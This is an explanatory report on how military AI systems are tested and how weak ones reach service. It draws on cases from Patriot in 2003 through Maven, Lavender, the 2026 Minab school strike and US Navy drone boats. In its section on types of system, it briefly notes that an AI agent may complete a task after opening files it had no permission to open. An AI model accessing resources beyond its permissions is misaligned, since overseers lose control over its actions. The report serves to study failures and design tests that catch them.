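# Technical integrity of military AI: how weak systems reach operational use and how testing can find them first

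## What technical integrity means for a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video, steer aircraft and munitions, propose targets, and do routine work such as predicting when an engine will need repair. US Department of Defense officials counted 378 uses of AI in the department as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A military AI system has technical integrity when it is safe, secure and fit for its stated use, and when there is evidence of this that applies to the version in service. This means that the system does what its maker claims, at a known error rate, in the conditions in which forces will use it, and that someone can show this before forces rely on it.

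### An engineering term

Australian defence regulators have used the term "technical integrity" since at least 2004 for ships, land equipment, aircraft and ammunition. The Australian Department of Defence's *Regulation of Technical Integrity of Australian Defence Force Materiel* (2025) is an instruction that the department issued in 2010, later cancelled, and released in 2025 under freedom-of-information rules. It defines an item's technical integrity as its "fitness for service, safety and compliance with regulations for environmental protection". Fitness for service means the ability to satisfy operational requirements. A ship therefore lacks technical integrity if it cannot do its job or if it endangers its crew.

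Some of the instruction's rules carry over fairly well to AI. Suppliers had to certify that their equipment met specified standards and suited its intended role, and regulators audited the evidence behind the certificates. After delivery, managers had to keep each item's design, build and maintenance in line with the standards behind its certificate, unless a regulator agreed otherwise. A certificate thus covered an item in a particular state. The service chiefs decided, outside this system, whether to accept equipment into service. They took the certificates into account but could weigh other factors against them.

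Such rules can weaken over time. The *Rizzo Review*, an independent inquiry into how the Australian Department of Defence repaired and managed its support ships, recommended that the department "reinstate the cultural importance of technical integrity", which implies that this importance had lapsed.

The definition needs two changes for AI. Security replaces environmental protection, because an attacker can change what a model does by tampering with its inputs or training data, without touching the machine that carries it. The definition must also include the evidence, because developers can retrain a model quickly, whereas shipyards seldom rebuild a hull. After retraining, the old test results apply to software that is no longer in use.

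### What the definition requires of AI

A military AI system must first perform adequately, which means that its error rate is low enough for the task in the stated operating conditions. Those conditions are the terrain, weather, sensors, targets, enemy action and users for which the system is approved. A reliable system keeps to that level of performance from one use to the next. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive that governs AI projects in the British forces, allows a reliable system to be less than entirely predictable, as long as its behaviour meets the intended outcomes within acceptable limits. The ministry concedes that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside the conditions it was designed for, or guarantee that it will be free of errors within them.

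Robustness concerns how a system behaves outside those conditions. *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, a training card for British defence project teams, defines a robust system as one that can handle inputs beyond its intended design without failing catastrophically. Testers cannot check this exhaustively because no one can list every such input. The US National Academies' study for the Air Force, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), calls it "a certainty" that models in the field will meet conditions absent from their training data.

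Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Operators need it because they can see the confidence figure on the screen but usually not the error rate. Security covers theft or loss of data, deliberate attack, and weaknesses that arise when the AI connects to other systems. Usability is whether operators can work the system properly and recognise when to doubt it. If they can't, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead to poor results from a system that performed well in laboratory tests. The UK Ministry of Defence requires its teams to involve users in testing, and to repeat this after software updates and retraining.

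The evidence has to match the current version of the system. Retraining can remove an ability that the previous version had (catastrophic forgetting), so the ministry requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. However, the ministry describes its directive as an "aiming point", and many of the supporting tools are still in development.

A system can have several of these properties and lack the rest. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical robot that goes through separate reviews. One team looks for familiar software weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts meet their reliability targets. Neither considers that an enemy could put a specially designed pattern in front of the camera, which could make the model misread the scene and send the robot into a dangerous manoeuvre.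 Both reviews can be correct and still leave the robot insecure. Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work at the Pentagon's AI office, want a single assurance case instead, a structured set of claims about the system with the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two.

Whether a system works is a separate question from whether forces may use it. Forces can use a face recogniser that rarely errs to hunt down people whom the law of war protects. A strike on an enemy radar may be lawful, but the missile's software may confuse the radar with a water tower. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, observe that a system alone rarely determines whether its use is permissible; the context and the limits on its use matter far more.

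Technical integrity overlaps with the legal and ethical questions about using a military AI system. A commander who has to judge the danger to civilians from an attack needs to know how often the weapon errs, and the UK Ministry of Defence counts reliability among its five ethical principles for AI. But either can change without the other. In January 2026 the US Department of Defense adopted a strategy under which, GAO reports, "Responsible AI" is to mean using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This widens what forces may do with a model but does not change the model's error rate.

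### Four kinds of system

Wood and colleagues examine military uses of AI by type and argue that a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. Test results often don't carry over between types either. This section distinguishes four types because they fail in different ways and testers need different equipment to detect those failures.

Target recognisers find and label objects in images, radar returns or sound. Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, does this with imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity. A recogniser's errors are misses and false alarms. Testers can count both if they know what was in the data.

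Autonomous vehicles and munitions turn sensor data into movement. A modest example is a module that the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones advertises, which keeps a drone on its target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. A more ambitious one is the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft that Boeing is developing to fly as a wingman to crewed aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that the overall activity of an autonomous system may be predictable while its individual actions are not. This makes testing harder, because testers mostly observe individual actions. Testers also need a range or a good simulator.

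Decision-support software collects, ranks or summarises information for a person who then decides. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, combines satellite, radar and social-media data and, by the company's account, answers questions in plain English. Mistakes in such software do not cause a crash, and the UK ministry warns that they can be subtle. It also warns that a believable but false answer from a language model may mislead operators into poor decisions. Testers often have no agreed right answer against which to score a recommendation.

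An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and tools. GAO found agents among the Pentagon uses of AI it examined. A tester has to judge every step as well as the result, because an agent may finish its task correctly after opening files it had no permission to open.

Real products combine these kinds of system. A munition may carry a recogniser, and an agent may take its facts from decision-support software, so good results for one component are not enough to show that the whole product works.

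### Counting a recogniser's errors

Recognisers are the easiest of the four to score, and engineers use the same measures throughout AI testing. In an invented example, a recogniser searches 1,000 images for missile launchers, and 50 of the images contain one.

| | Launcher present | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

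Recall is the share of real targets that the recogniser finds (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of empty images that set off an alert (95 of 950, or 10%). Some engineers instead count false alarms per hour or per square kilometre, and those figures are not comparable with this rate. Precision is the share of alerts that are right (40 of 135, or about 30%). So a recogniser with respectable recall and a false-alarm rate that sounds tolerable is wrong in about seven out of ten alerts. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 images that the recogniser handles correctly, is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% that a broken recogniser would score if it never raised an alert.

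Precision is low in this example because launchers are rare. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of images with a target in them, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suspected launchers can be found with software that flags 80% of images containing a launcher and 10% of images without one. Its precision, the share of flagged images that do contain a launcher, is 89% when half the images contain one but about 7% when one in a hundred does. A vendor could demonstrate the software on the evenly split images and report 89% in good faith, but a unit using it to search open country would get about 7%.

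Precision and recall also depend on the alert threshold. A recogniser usually computes a score for each image and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold, which its developers or users can change. With a higher threshold, it might find only 30 of the 50 launchers and raise 19 false alarms. Precision would double to 61% and recall would drop to 60%. Because changing the threshold can improve one measure while worsening the other, a claim about performance needs to include both, measured at the same threshold.

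Testers check calibration by taking all the alerts with a similar stated confidence, such as about 90%, and counting how many were right. At 90%, about nine in ten should be. If all 135 alerts in the table carried that confidence, the recogniser would be badly overconfident, as an experimental US Air Force missile recogniser proved to be. But calibration is worth little by itself. Software that gave each of the 1,000 images a 5% chance of containing a launcher would be perfectly calibrated on this collection but useless for finding launchers.

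### When a system is sub-standard

A system is sub-standard if it falls short of its stated requirement or performs worse than the people or equipment it replaces. The measured performance of those people or that equipment is the baseline. A system can also fall short of the vendor's claim, but this means only that the buyer got less than the seller promised, which may or may not be less than forces need.

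A system can pass by one yardstick and fail by another. The recogniser with 80% recall meets a requirement of 75%, but it is sub-standard against the baseline if trained analysts find 90% of the launchers in the same images with no more false alarms. If the brochure promised 95%, the vendor has also overstated its case. The reverse can happen when someone writes a requirement without finding out what analysts achieve. If the requirement is 95% and analysts at the end of a long shift find 60%, the recogniser fails its requirement but would still be an improvement.

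British guidance tends to judge AI against the people or methods it replaces, though some of it is stricter than the rest. Under the UK Ministry of Defence directive, a team whose AI replaces an existing method must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent". The training card *Measuring Reliability*, made in collaboration with Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory, goes further and requires AI that replaces people or established methods to perform at least as reliably as they do. Both rules require someone to have measured how well people do the same task. An overall comparison can also hide a loss that matters, for instance if the software does better than analysts on tanks in the open but much worse on ambulances.

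Vendors' claims are often not about performance. A press report on the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile from the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, describes an algorithm that learned from more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make less than ten hours of film and question whether that is enough for a reliable weapon. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills can differ from one another far more than neighbouring frames of a film. But they are right to be suspicious of the number, because it measures only the amount of training material, and a buyer cannot work out from it how often the missile would lock on to the wrong object.

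### Verification, validation and the two kinds of test

Verification shows that a system meets its requirements, and validation shows that it meets its users' needs. A recogniser required only to achieve 75% recall on daylight images passes verification if it does so. It still fails validation if the unit that receives it works at night, and the fault then lies with whoever wrote the requirement.

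Machine learning systems are harder to verify than ordinary software. Engineers normally trace each requirement down through more detailed ones to the code that fulfils it and to a test of that code. With a trained model, the trace often stops partway because the behaviour comes from the data rather than from code a programmer wrote. The UK ministry therefore requires a demonstration that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement.

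Armed forces divide this work into two kinds of test. Developmental tests show whether the system meets its technical specification. Operational tests show whether it works for its mission when typical users operate it under conditions as close to combat as testers can manage. A developmental test of a recogniser might score its output on stored images. In an operational test, a crew would use it on a live feed, under time pressure, while an opposing team hid the launchers. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, caution that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, so good results in developmental tests do not guarantee good results in operational ones.

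The US Air Force has traditionally run developmental test before operational test. According to the National Academies, a system that fails developmental test goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational test goes back to developmental test. A system that passes both is ready for fielding, which means being issued to forces for operational use. Operational use means real missions, as opposed to trials, exercises or demonstrations.

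The Academies judge that this sequence has worked well for most Air Force weapons over 70 years but fails for AI. It suits a design that eventually stops changing, whereas AI developers train a model, test it, and retrain it as conditions in the field change, so neither kind of test is ever quite finished. Equipment in service also has to record the data on which the model went wrong so that developers can use it in the next round of training. The Academies found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI.

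The US Department of Defense has since issued separate guidance for operational and developmental testing. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It comes from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently oversees operational tests. Two months later, a different office issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

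## Failures in systems that recognise and select targets

The American guidance on testing AI is newer than most of the publicly known failures. Five cases stand out among systems that recognise or select targets, and the evidence for them varies a good deal. An official task force investigated the Patriot missile system, but the public learned of an Air Force system for recognising missiles only because a general mentioned it, and nearly everything published about Lavender, an Israeli system, comes from anonymous officers. The Air Force system failed in a trial, while the other four cases concern operational use. Patriot did not use machine learning, and it is doubtful whether AI caused the worst of the five, the bombing of an Iranian school in 2026.

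### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

Patriot's computers sort whatever the radar picks up into types of aircraft and missile, and operators see the results as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explained. The system also sends aircraft a coded query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Engineers wrote the sorting criteria in advance, using factors such as speed and course. Because this is rule-based automation that was not trained on data, a tester could in principle read the rule that produced a mistake.

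In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The British accident summary, quoted in The Register (2004), states that the aircraft had been "wrongly identified as an Iraqi Anti-Radiation Missile". The operators saw the symbol for such a missile coming towards them and got no reply to their IFF query. British investigators also criticised the sorting criteria. These covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the few types Iraq might have had, which made them broad enough to match a descending jet.

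On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Nathan White. This time the computers had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a command post told the battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic-fire mode, so the interceptors launched as soon as the launchers were ready, without a separate order to fire.

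US Central Command, which ran the campaign, blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The British defence ministry accepted that the aircraft's IFF had failed, but also pointed to inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft. These accounts are compatible, but the transponder failure only explains why the crew could not confirm that the Tornado was friendly. It does not explain why the Patriot's computers displayed the aircraft as a missile.

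The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found three main shortfalls, but warned that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes. First, the IFF system performed very poorly. Second, batteries had weak links to other radars and headquarters, so a crew could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's way of working was suited to heavy missile attack, when people are too slow to respond, and not to this war. Its operating protocol was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

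In Iraq, friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, against some 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriot crews also fired on two friendly aircraft. That is about one mistake per 20,000 sorties, a rate that few tests would be large enough to detect. But nearly one in five of the targets they fired on was friendly. The same effect made the launcher recogniser's alerts, described in the last section, less trustworthy as launchers became rarer.

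The board still called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success", because crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Someone who measured only interceptions would have seen nothing wrong. A useful operational test would have included many friendly aircraft, a few with their transponders off, and very few missiles, with the battery cut off from its headquarters. Testers could then have counted how often the computers labelled an aircraft as a missile and how often the crew noticed the error.

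Training exercises had in effect already served as part of that test. The board noted that IFF had performed badly in many of them, and was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. It recommended repairing IFF, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control over what a battery does, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training.

### The Air Force missile recogniser, 2021

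Unlike Patriot, a trained recogniser has no written criteria that an investigator can criticise. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer on the US Air Force staff, described an experimental program for recognising missiles, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

The program did well at first, on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down on several missiles. Simpson estimated its accuracy on the new data at perhaps 25%, although its confidence was about 90%. "It was confidently wrong," Simpson said, and blamed the choice of training data rather than the algorithm.

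An operator who trusted the stated confidence would expect 10 wrong answers in every 100 but get about 75. Raising the alert threshold would not have helped much, because the wrong answers also had high confidence.

The 25% figure came from a test, although Military Times later described it as a result "in real conditions", which could suggest combat. Nobody has reported that the program reached forces. The evidence is rather thin, because Simpson gave round figures without a sample size and did not explain whether "accuracy" covered missed missiles, false alarms or both. No one appears to have contradicted the account, but people outside the Air Force have not been able to check it.

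The Air Force exposed this fault by testing the program on data from a sensor and an angle that the training data lacked. If the testers had used only held-back images from the first sensor, as developers routinely do, the program would probably have kept its good score and looked well calibrated. This failure is relatively reassuring because the Air Force found the weakness while the program was still an experiment.

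### Maven, from 2017 to the war in Iran

Maven, the Pentagon's best-known image-recognition system, went into operational use in December 2017, after only six months of work. Its team took an algorithm to the Middle East to search video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relayed a report that a week into "combat trials" the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, but did not explain how this was measured.

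*AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a February 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, reported on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had tried out Maven more thoroughly than any other unit. Soldiers in the corps correctly identified objects such as tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. These two figures have since been widely quoted, often without their source. On a snowy day, Maven's accuracy dropped to around 30%. Much of its training imagery showed deserts, and it did worse in other terrain.

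Measured against trained soldiers, Maven's recogniser was therefore sub-standard in 2024, but it could still have been useful. If soldiers have time to look at only half the incoming images and find 84% of the tanks in that half, they find 42% of all the tanks, while software that processes every image finds 60%. On these numbers, the soldiers find more tanks than the software only if they can look at more than about 71% of the images. This comparison leaves out false alarms, for which Manson's article gives no rate. A recogniser that found 60% of the tanks but also marked every barn as a tank would only waste the soldiers' time.

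In snow, the same calculation favours soldiers over the software. They would match it by looking at a little over a third of the images, provided that snow did not hamper them as well. Somebody evidently measured Maven in bad weather, since the figure exists, but there is no public sign that the result led to a limit on use, such as an instruction not to rely on the recogniser over snow until a retrained version had passed testing.

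Maven now does much more than recognise targets. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds, combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications and intelligence reports. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on how commanders used Maven in the 2026 campaign. They used it to see enemy positions on one map, find the unit best placed to strike a target, and generate plans of attack that included the choice of munition.

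*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it long-term status, and that the system supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. According to a Lawfare review of Manson's book on the project, Maven also reportedly supported the capture of Venezuela's president.

Published claims for Maven now mostly concern speed. Probasco's (2024) study of the 18th Airborne Corps, *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the output of one that had needed some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson, put the system's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson worries that people are losing the ability to cross-check. At 5,000 a day, the system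 would produce a target about every 17 seconds. If a person spent ten minutes checking each one, the work would take about 830 hours a day, or some 70 people working 12-hour shifts on nothing else.

The accounts of the Iran campaign do not include an error rate, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published any accuracy figure for Maven since the 2024 article. The older figures describe how well one version of a recogniser identified objects in images, and newer models may well recognise tanks far better. A commander in 2026 needed to know how often the whole system proposed something that was not a lawful military target. Critics blame excessive reliance on AI for civilian deaths in the campaign, while the White House maintains that every target was legitimate. Measuring how many proposed targets were wrong, and how many of those errors reviewers caught, would help to settle the dispute.

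### Lavender, 2023 and 2024

An error rate has been reported for the Israeli system, though the Israeli military disputes nearly all of the reporting around it. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, interviewed six intelligence officers for *Lavender*, an article that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. They described software that gave most of Gaza's residents a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely each was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known members and looked for people with similar features, such as membership of a messaging group with a known militant. The officers said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

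By this account, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war and found 90% of them correct. The army then approved wide use of the lists. In the terms of the earlier launcher example, this is a precision of 90%. The share of real militants whom the system missed is unknown. If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the whole list were not militants. In a population of more than two million, that would be a false-alarm rate below 0.2%, but each false alarm could put a person's home on a list of targets.

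The 10% error rate also depended on who counted as a militant. One officer told Abraham that the developers had used the label loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data. Others said the length of the list changed with the threshold. A commander can learn little from a sample taken at one threshold about the names added at a lower one, and those names are likely to be the weakest cases.

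Officers were supposed to catch the mistakes. Several told Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check can only catch cases where the system has wrongly selected a woman, so it would miss a male police officer or a man who had inherited a militant's telephone.

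The Israel Defense Forces rejected the account in a statement that *The Guardian* printed. They said that they use no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. They also said that their directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions of international law. Neither side has released documents that would let an outsider determine which account is correct. Because the officers and the military disagree about what the software does, as well as how well it does it, even the claim that Lavender is machine learning in operational use depends on the officers' testimony.

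If the officers are right, the army ran a test before relying on the list but misjudged the results. In a better test, a separate team would have assessed the sampled people without seeing their ratings, using a written definition of a combatant, and repeated the assessment whenever the threshold or the model changed. The 20-second review also needed a test. Supervisors could have slipped the names of known civilians into the queue and counted how many the reviewers removed.

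### The school in Minab, 2026

The main fault in the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran, seems to lie in the records about a building, whereas the officers in Abraham's account worried about software that misjudged people. At least one US missile hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, according to a reconstruction by the Associated Press (2026). Iranian state media put the dead at 168, most of them children, while a United Nations mission counted 157.

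The school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported from an analysis of satellite images that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. Anyone who compared recent images with old ones before the strike could have seen that the site had changed.

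The people who prepared the strike apparently did not make that comparison. Futurism, summarising a *New York Times* story, described a preliminary military finding that Central Command officers had built the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Decoder, citing a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reported that an analyst had noted in 2019 that the building was a school, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people working from old information rather than AI.

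Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council to investigate abuses in Iran concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. They found that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the neighbouring compound explains the damage. The mistake therefore came earlier, when someone or something put the school on a list of targets. The experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The US government rejects their report.

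Maven's role remains unclear. According to the *New York Times* story, the military's inquiry was examining whether AI models or other data tools had contributed. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target, so that claim is second-hand here. David Petraeus, a retired US general, thought that AI had helped with the targeting and that a person had made the final decision, but he was speaking as a well-informed outsider.

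If Maven did recommend the school, the software more likely retrieved an old database entry and displayed it accurately. A recognition model could have misclassified the building as a barracks, but no published evidence points to this. Every algorithm in the chain could therefore have met its specification. But a targeting system that proposes a school is not fit for its use, whether the fault lies in a model or in an outdated record.

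Two inexpensive tests could have found the weakness before the war. Inspectors could have compared a random sample of sites from the targeting database with current images and public maps, and reported how many entries were wrong. They could also have placed known schools and clinics in a copy of the database under old military labels, then run the normal targeting process to see how many were approved as targets. A Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm had called for more careful mapping of where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year.

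Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts favour software that checks target lists against services such as Google Maps and sends anomalies to a person. Such software could well have flagged the school in Minab, but it would also miss some errors and could add to automation bias among reviewers.

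### Ignored warnings and secret results

In several of these cases, someone knew about the problem beforehand. Exercises had shown that Patriot's IFF was unreliable, Maven's users knew it had trouble with snow, and an analyst had recorded that the building in Minab was a school. More testing alone would not have been enough, because the results also had to reach someone with the power to restrict the system or correct the data. What was known about Patriot and the Minab school did not lead to a fix in time, and there is no public evidence on whether it did for Maven.

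The people meant to catch errors were also badly placed to do so. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol, and reviewers who opened the file on the Minab site would have found it listed as a military target. A person can correct the software only with information the software lacks and time to use it. The human who makes the final decision, often cited by armed forces as the safeguard, adds little when relying on the same faulty record as the software.

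Secrecy makes it hard to say how common such failures are. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its Patriot findings and kept the full report classified. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress told reporters that the Pentagon gave its Minab inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April 2026, and that Central Command then held on to it. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) described a plan to hold it back until after the November elections. Two weeks after the vote, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) assessed the strike's legality from the evidence available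 to outsiders.

Armed forces have some good reasons for secrecy. An enemy who learned that a recogniser fails in snow would know when to move tanks. But secrecy also skews the public record towards errors that killed an ally or a large number of children, and towards those that an insider chose to describe. The public is unlikely to hear about a recogniser that misses a third of its targets, or about one that works well, so nobody can calculate from these five cases how often military AI fails.

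## Failures in drones, uncrewed vessels and command software

Drones and drone boats fail more visibly than targeting software because a crash leaves wreckage and often a video. More of their failures have therefore become public, although much of the detail comes from leaked documents and from companies defending a product. The best-documented recent cases are the US Navy's drone boats, the aircraft and command software of the American firm Anduril, and two German strike drones, Stark's Virtus and Helsing's HX-2. The makers advertise autonomy or AI in nearly all of these systems, but the failures were usually in something more ordinary, such as a rotor, a launcher, a radio link or the connection between two companies' programs.

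### The US Navy's drone boats, 2025

The drone boats that Ukraine has used against Russia's Black Sea Fleet are mostly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each, Reuters reported in August 2025. The US Navy had a harder goal. It wanted boats that move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. BlackSea Technologies built one model, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), under Navy commitments of at least $160 million, and its rival Saronic built another, the Corsair. Anduril and the defence contractor L3Harris wrote autonomy software for GARCs. In April 2025 the Navy office that buys drone boats announced a successful demonstration of such software and called it "a major step forward". Three failures followed in trials between May and July.

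In May 2025 the Navy was launching 30 boats that ran Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Wall Street Journal reported this in November 2025, in an article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Idling is sensible for a single boat that rejects its inputs, but a group of motionless boats endangers other vessels, and crews were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately. The Navy maintained that it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* relays the company's reply that a software fault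 had affected several boats and that engineers fixed it before testing resumed.

The June accident was more dangerous. Katrina Manson describes it in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). Support vessels were towing GARCs out to sea with autonomy switched off when an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message to one that ran L3Harris's software. The message removed the lock on autonomy mode. In that mode the boat had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat. It lurched forward and sped off, swerving back and forth in front of the towboat and capsizing it. Then, for reasons that remain unclear, it turned towards the captain in the water, and another captain steered a vessel between them.

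For at least part of those three minutes, the software seems to have been following its rule. The design was weak because it let one mistaken message remove the lock and gave the towboat's captain no way to take control. Testers could have found both problems by tying a GARC to a pier and sending it commands it was supposed to ignore. After the accident, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. L3Harris pointed out that the operator was not its employee.

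In July, a boat stalled off the California coast during a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best drone boats. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Saronic had built one boat and BlackSea the other. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that this accident and one in June both came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The AI itself may have failed in the collision, but there is no public explanation of whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one, detected it and kept going, or missed an order to stop.

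The Pentagon's innovation unit then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. Replicator, the programme paying for many of these drones, delivered hundreds by its August 2025 deadline instead of the thousands it had promised. According to Manson, its creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel.

They, or their successors, became comfortable within a year. A Corsair rescued a helicopter crew downed at sea, according to a June report by Novelly (2026), *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*. In July, US forces used three Corsairs to strike a maintenance facility at an Iranian naval base. This was the first American use of sea drones in combat, according to Barrett (2026), *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*. These are real achievements, but one rescue and one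 strike with three boats are too few to establish an error rate. Hitting a fixed building is also probably easier for the autonomy software than moving among dozens of other boats, where it had failed.

Failures so early in a boat's life suggest immature technology, which is common across American weapons programmes. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes on the Pentagon's fast track for prototyping and fielding began with immature technologies, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). GAO wants such programmes either to start with mature technologies or to develop the immature ones separately, and the Department of Defense has agreed.

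### Anduril's aircraft and command software

Anduril described its Altius drone, which can conduct surveillance or deliver a munition, as battle-ready, and says it has sent hundreds to Ukraine. In November 2025 a US military plane released one over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether it could fly and conduct surveillance. The drone fell 8,000 feet to the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards. Reuters reported both crashes in *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, citing an Air Force test summary. The causes are not public.

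Anduril replied that test failures are "a natural – and intentional – part" of development. It says more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and critics have picked out a handful of them. The company says routine checks during one Altius trial exposed a software problem that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers paused the demonstration and fixed the fault, and the drone flew two days later.

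This defence is weaker for Altius than for a prototype, because Ukraine had been receiving the drone since 2023. A company that never crashed a prototype would probably be testing too gently. But if the aircraft that crashed in Florida matched those in service, soldiers may have had the same fault. If it was a new version, the more than 2,000 flight hours that Anduril also cites in Altius's defence were flown largely by older ones. Flight hours also don't show how often a drone fails. Two crashes would be unremarkable for an experimental drone in several hundred launches but alarming in ten, and Reuters could not establish how many Altius test flights had failed. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced a further purchase of the drones, worth up to $50 million.

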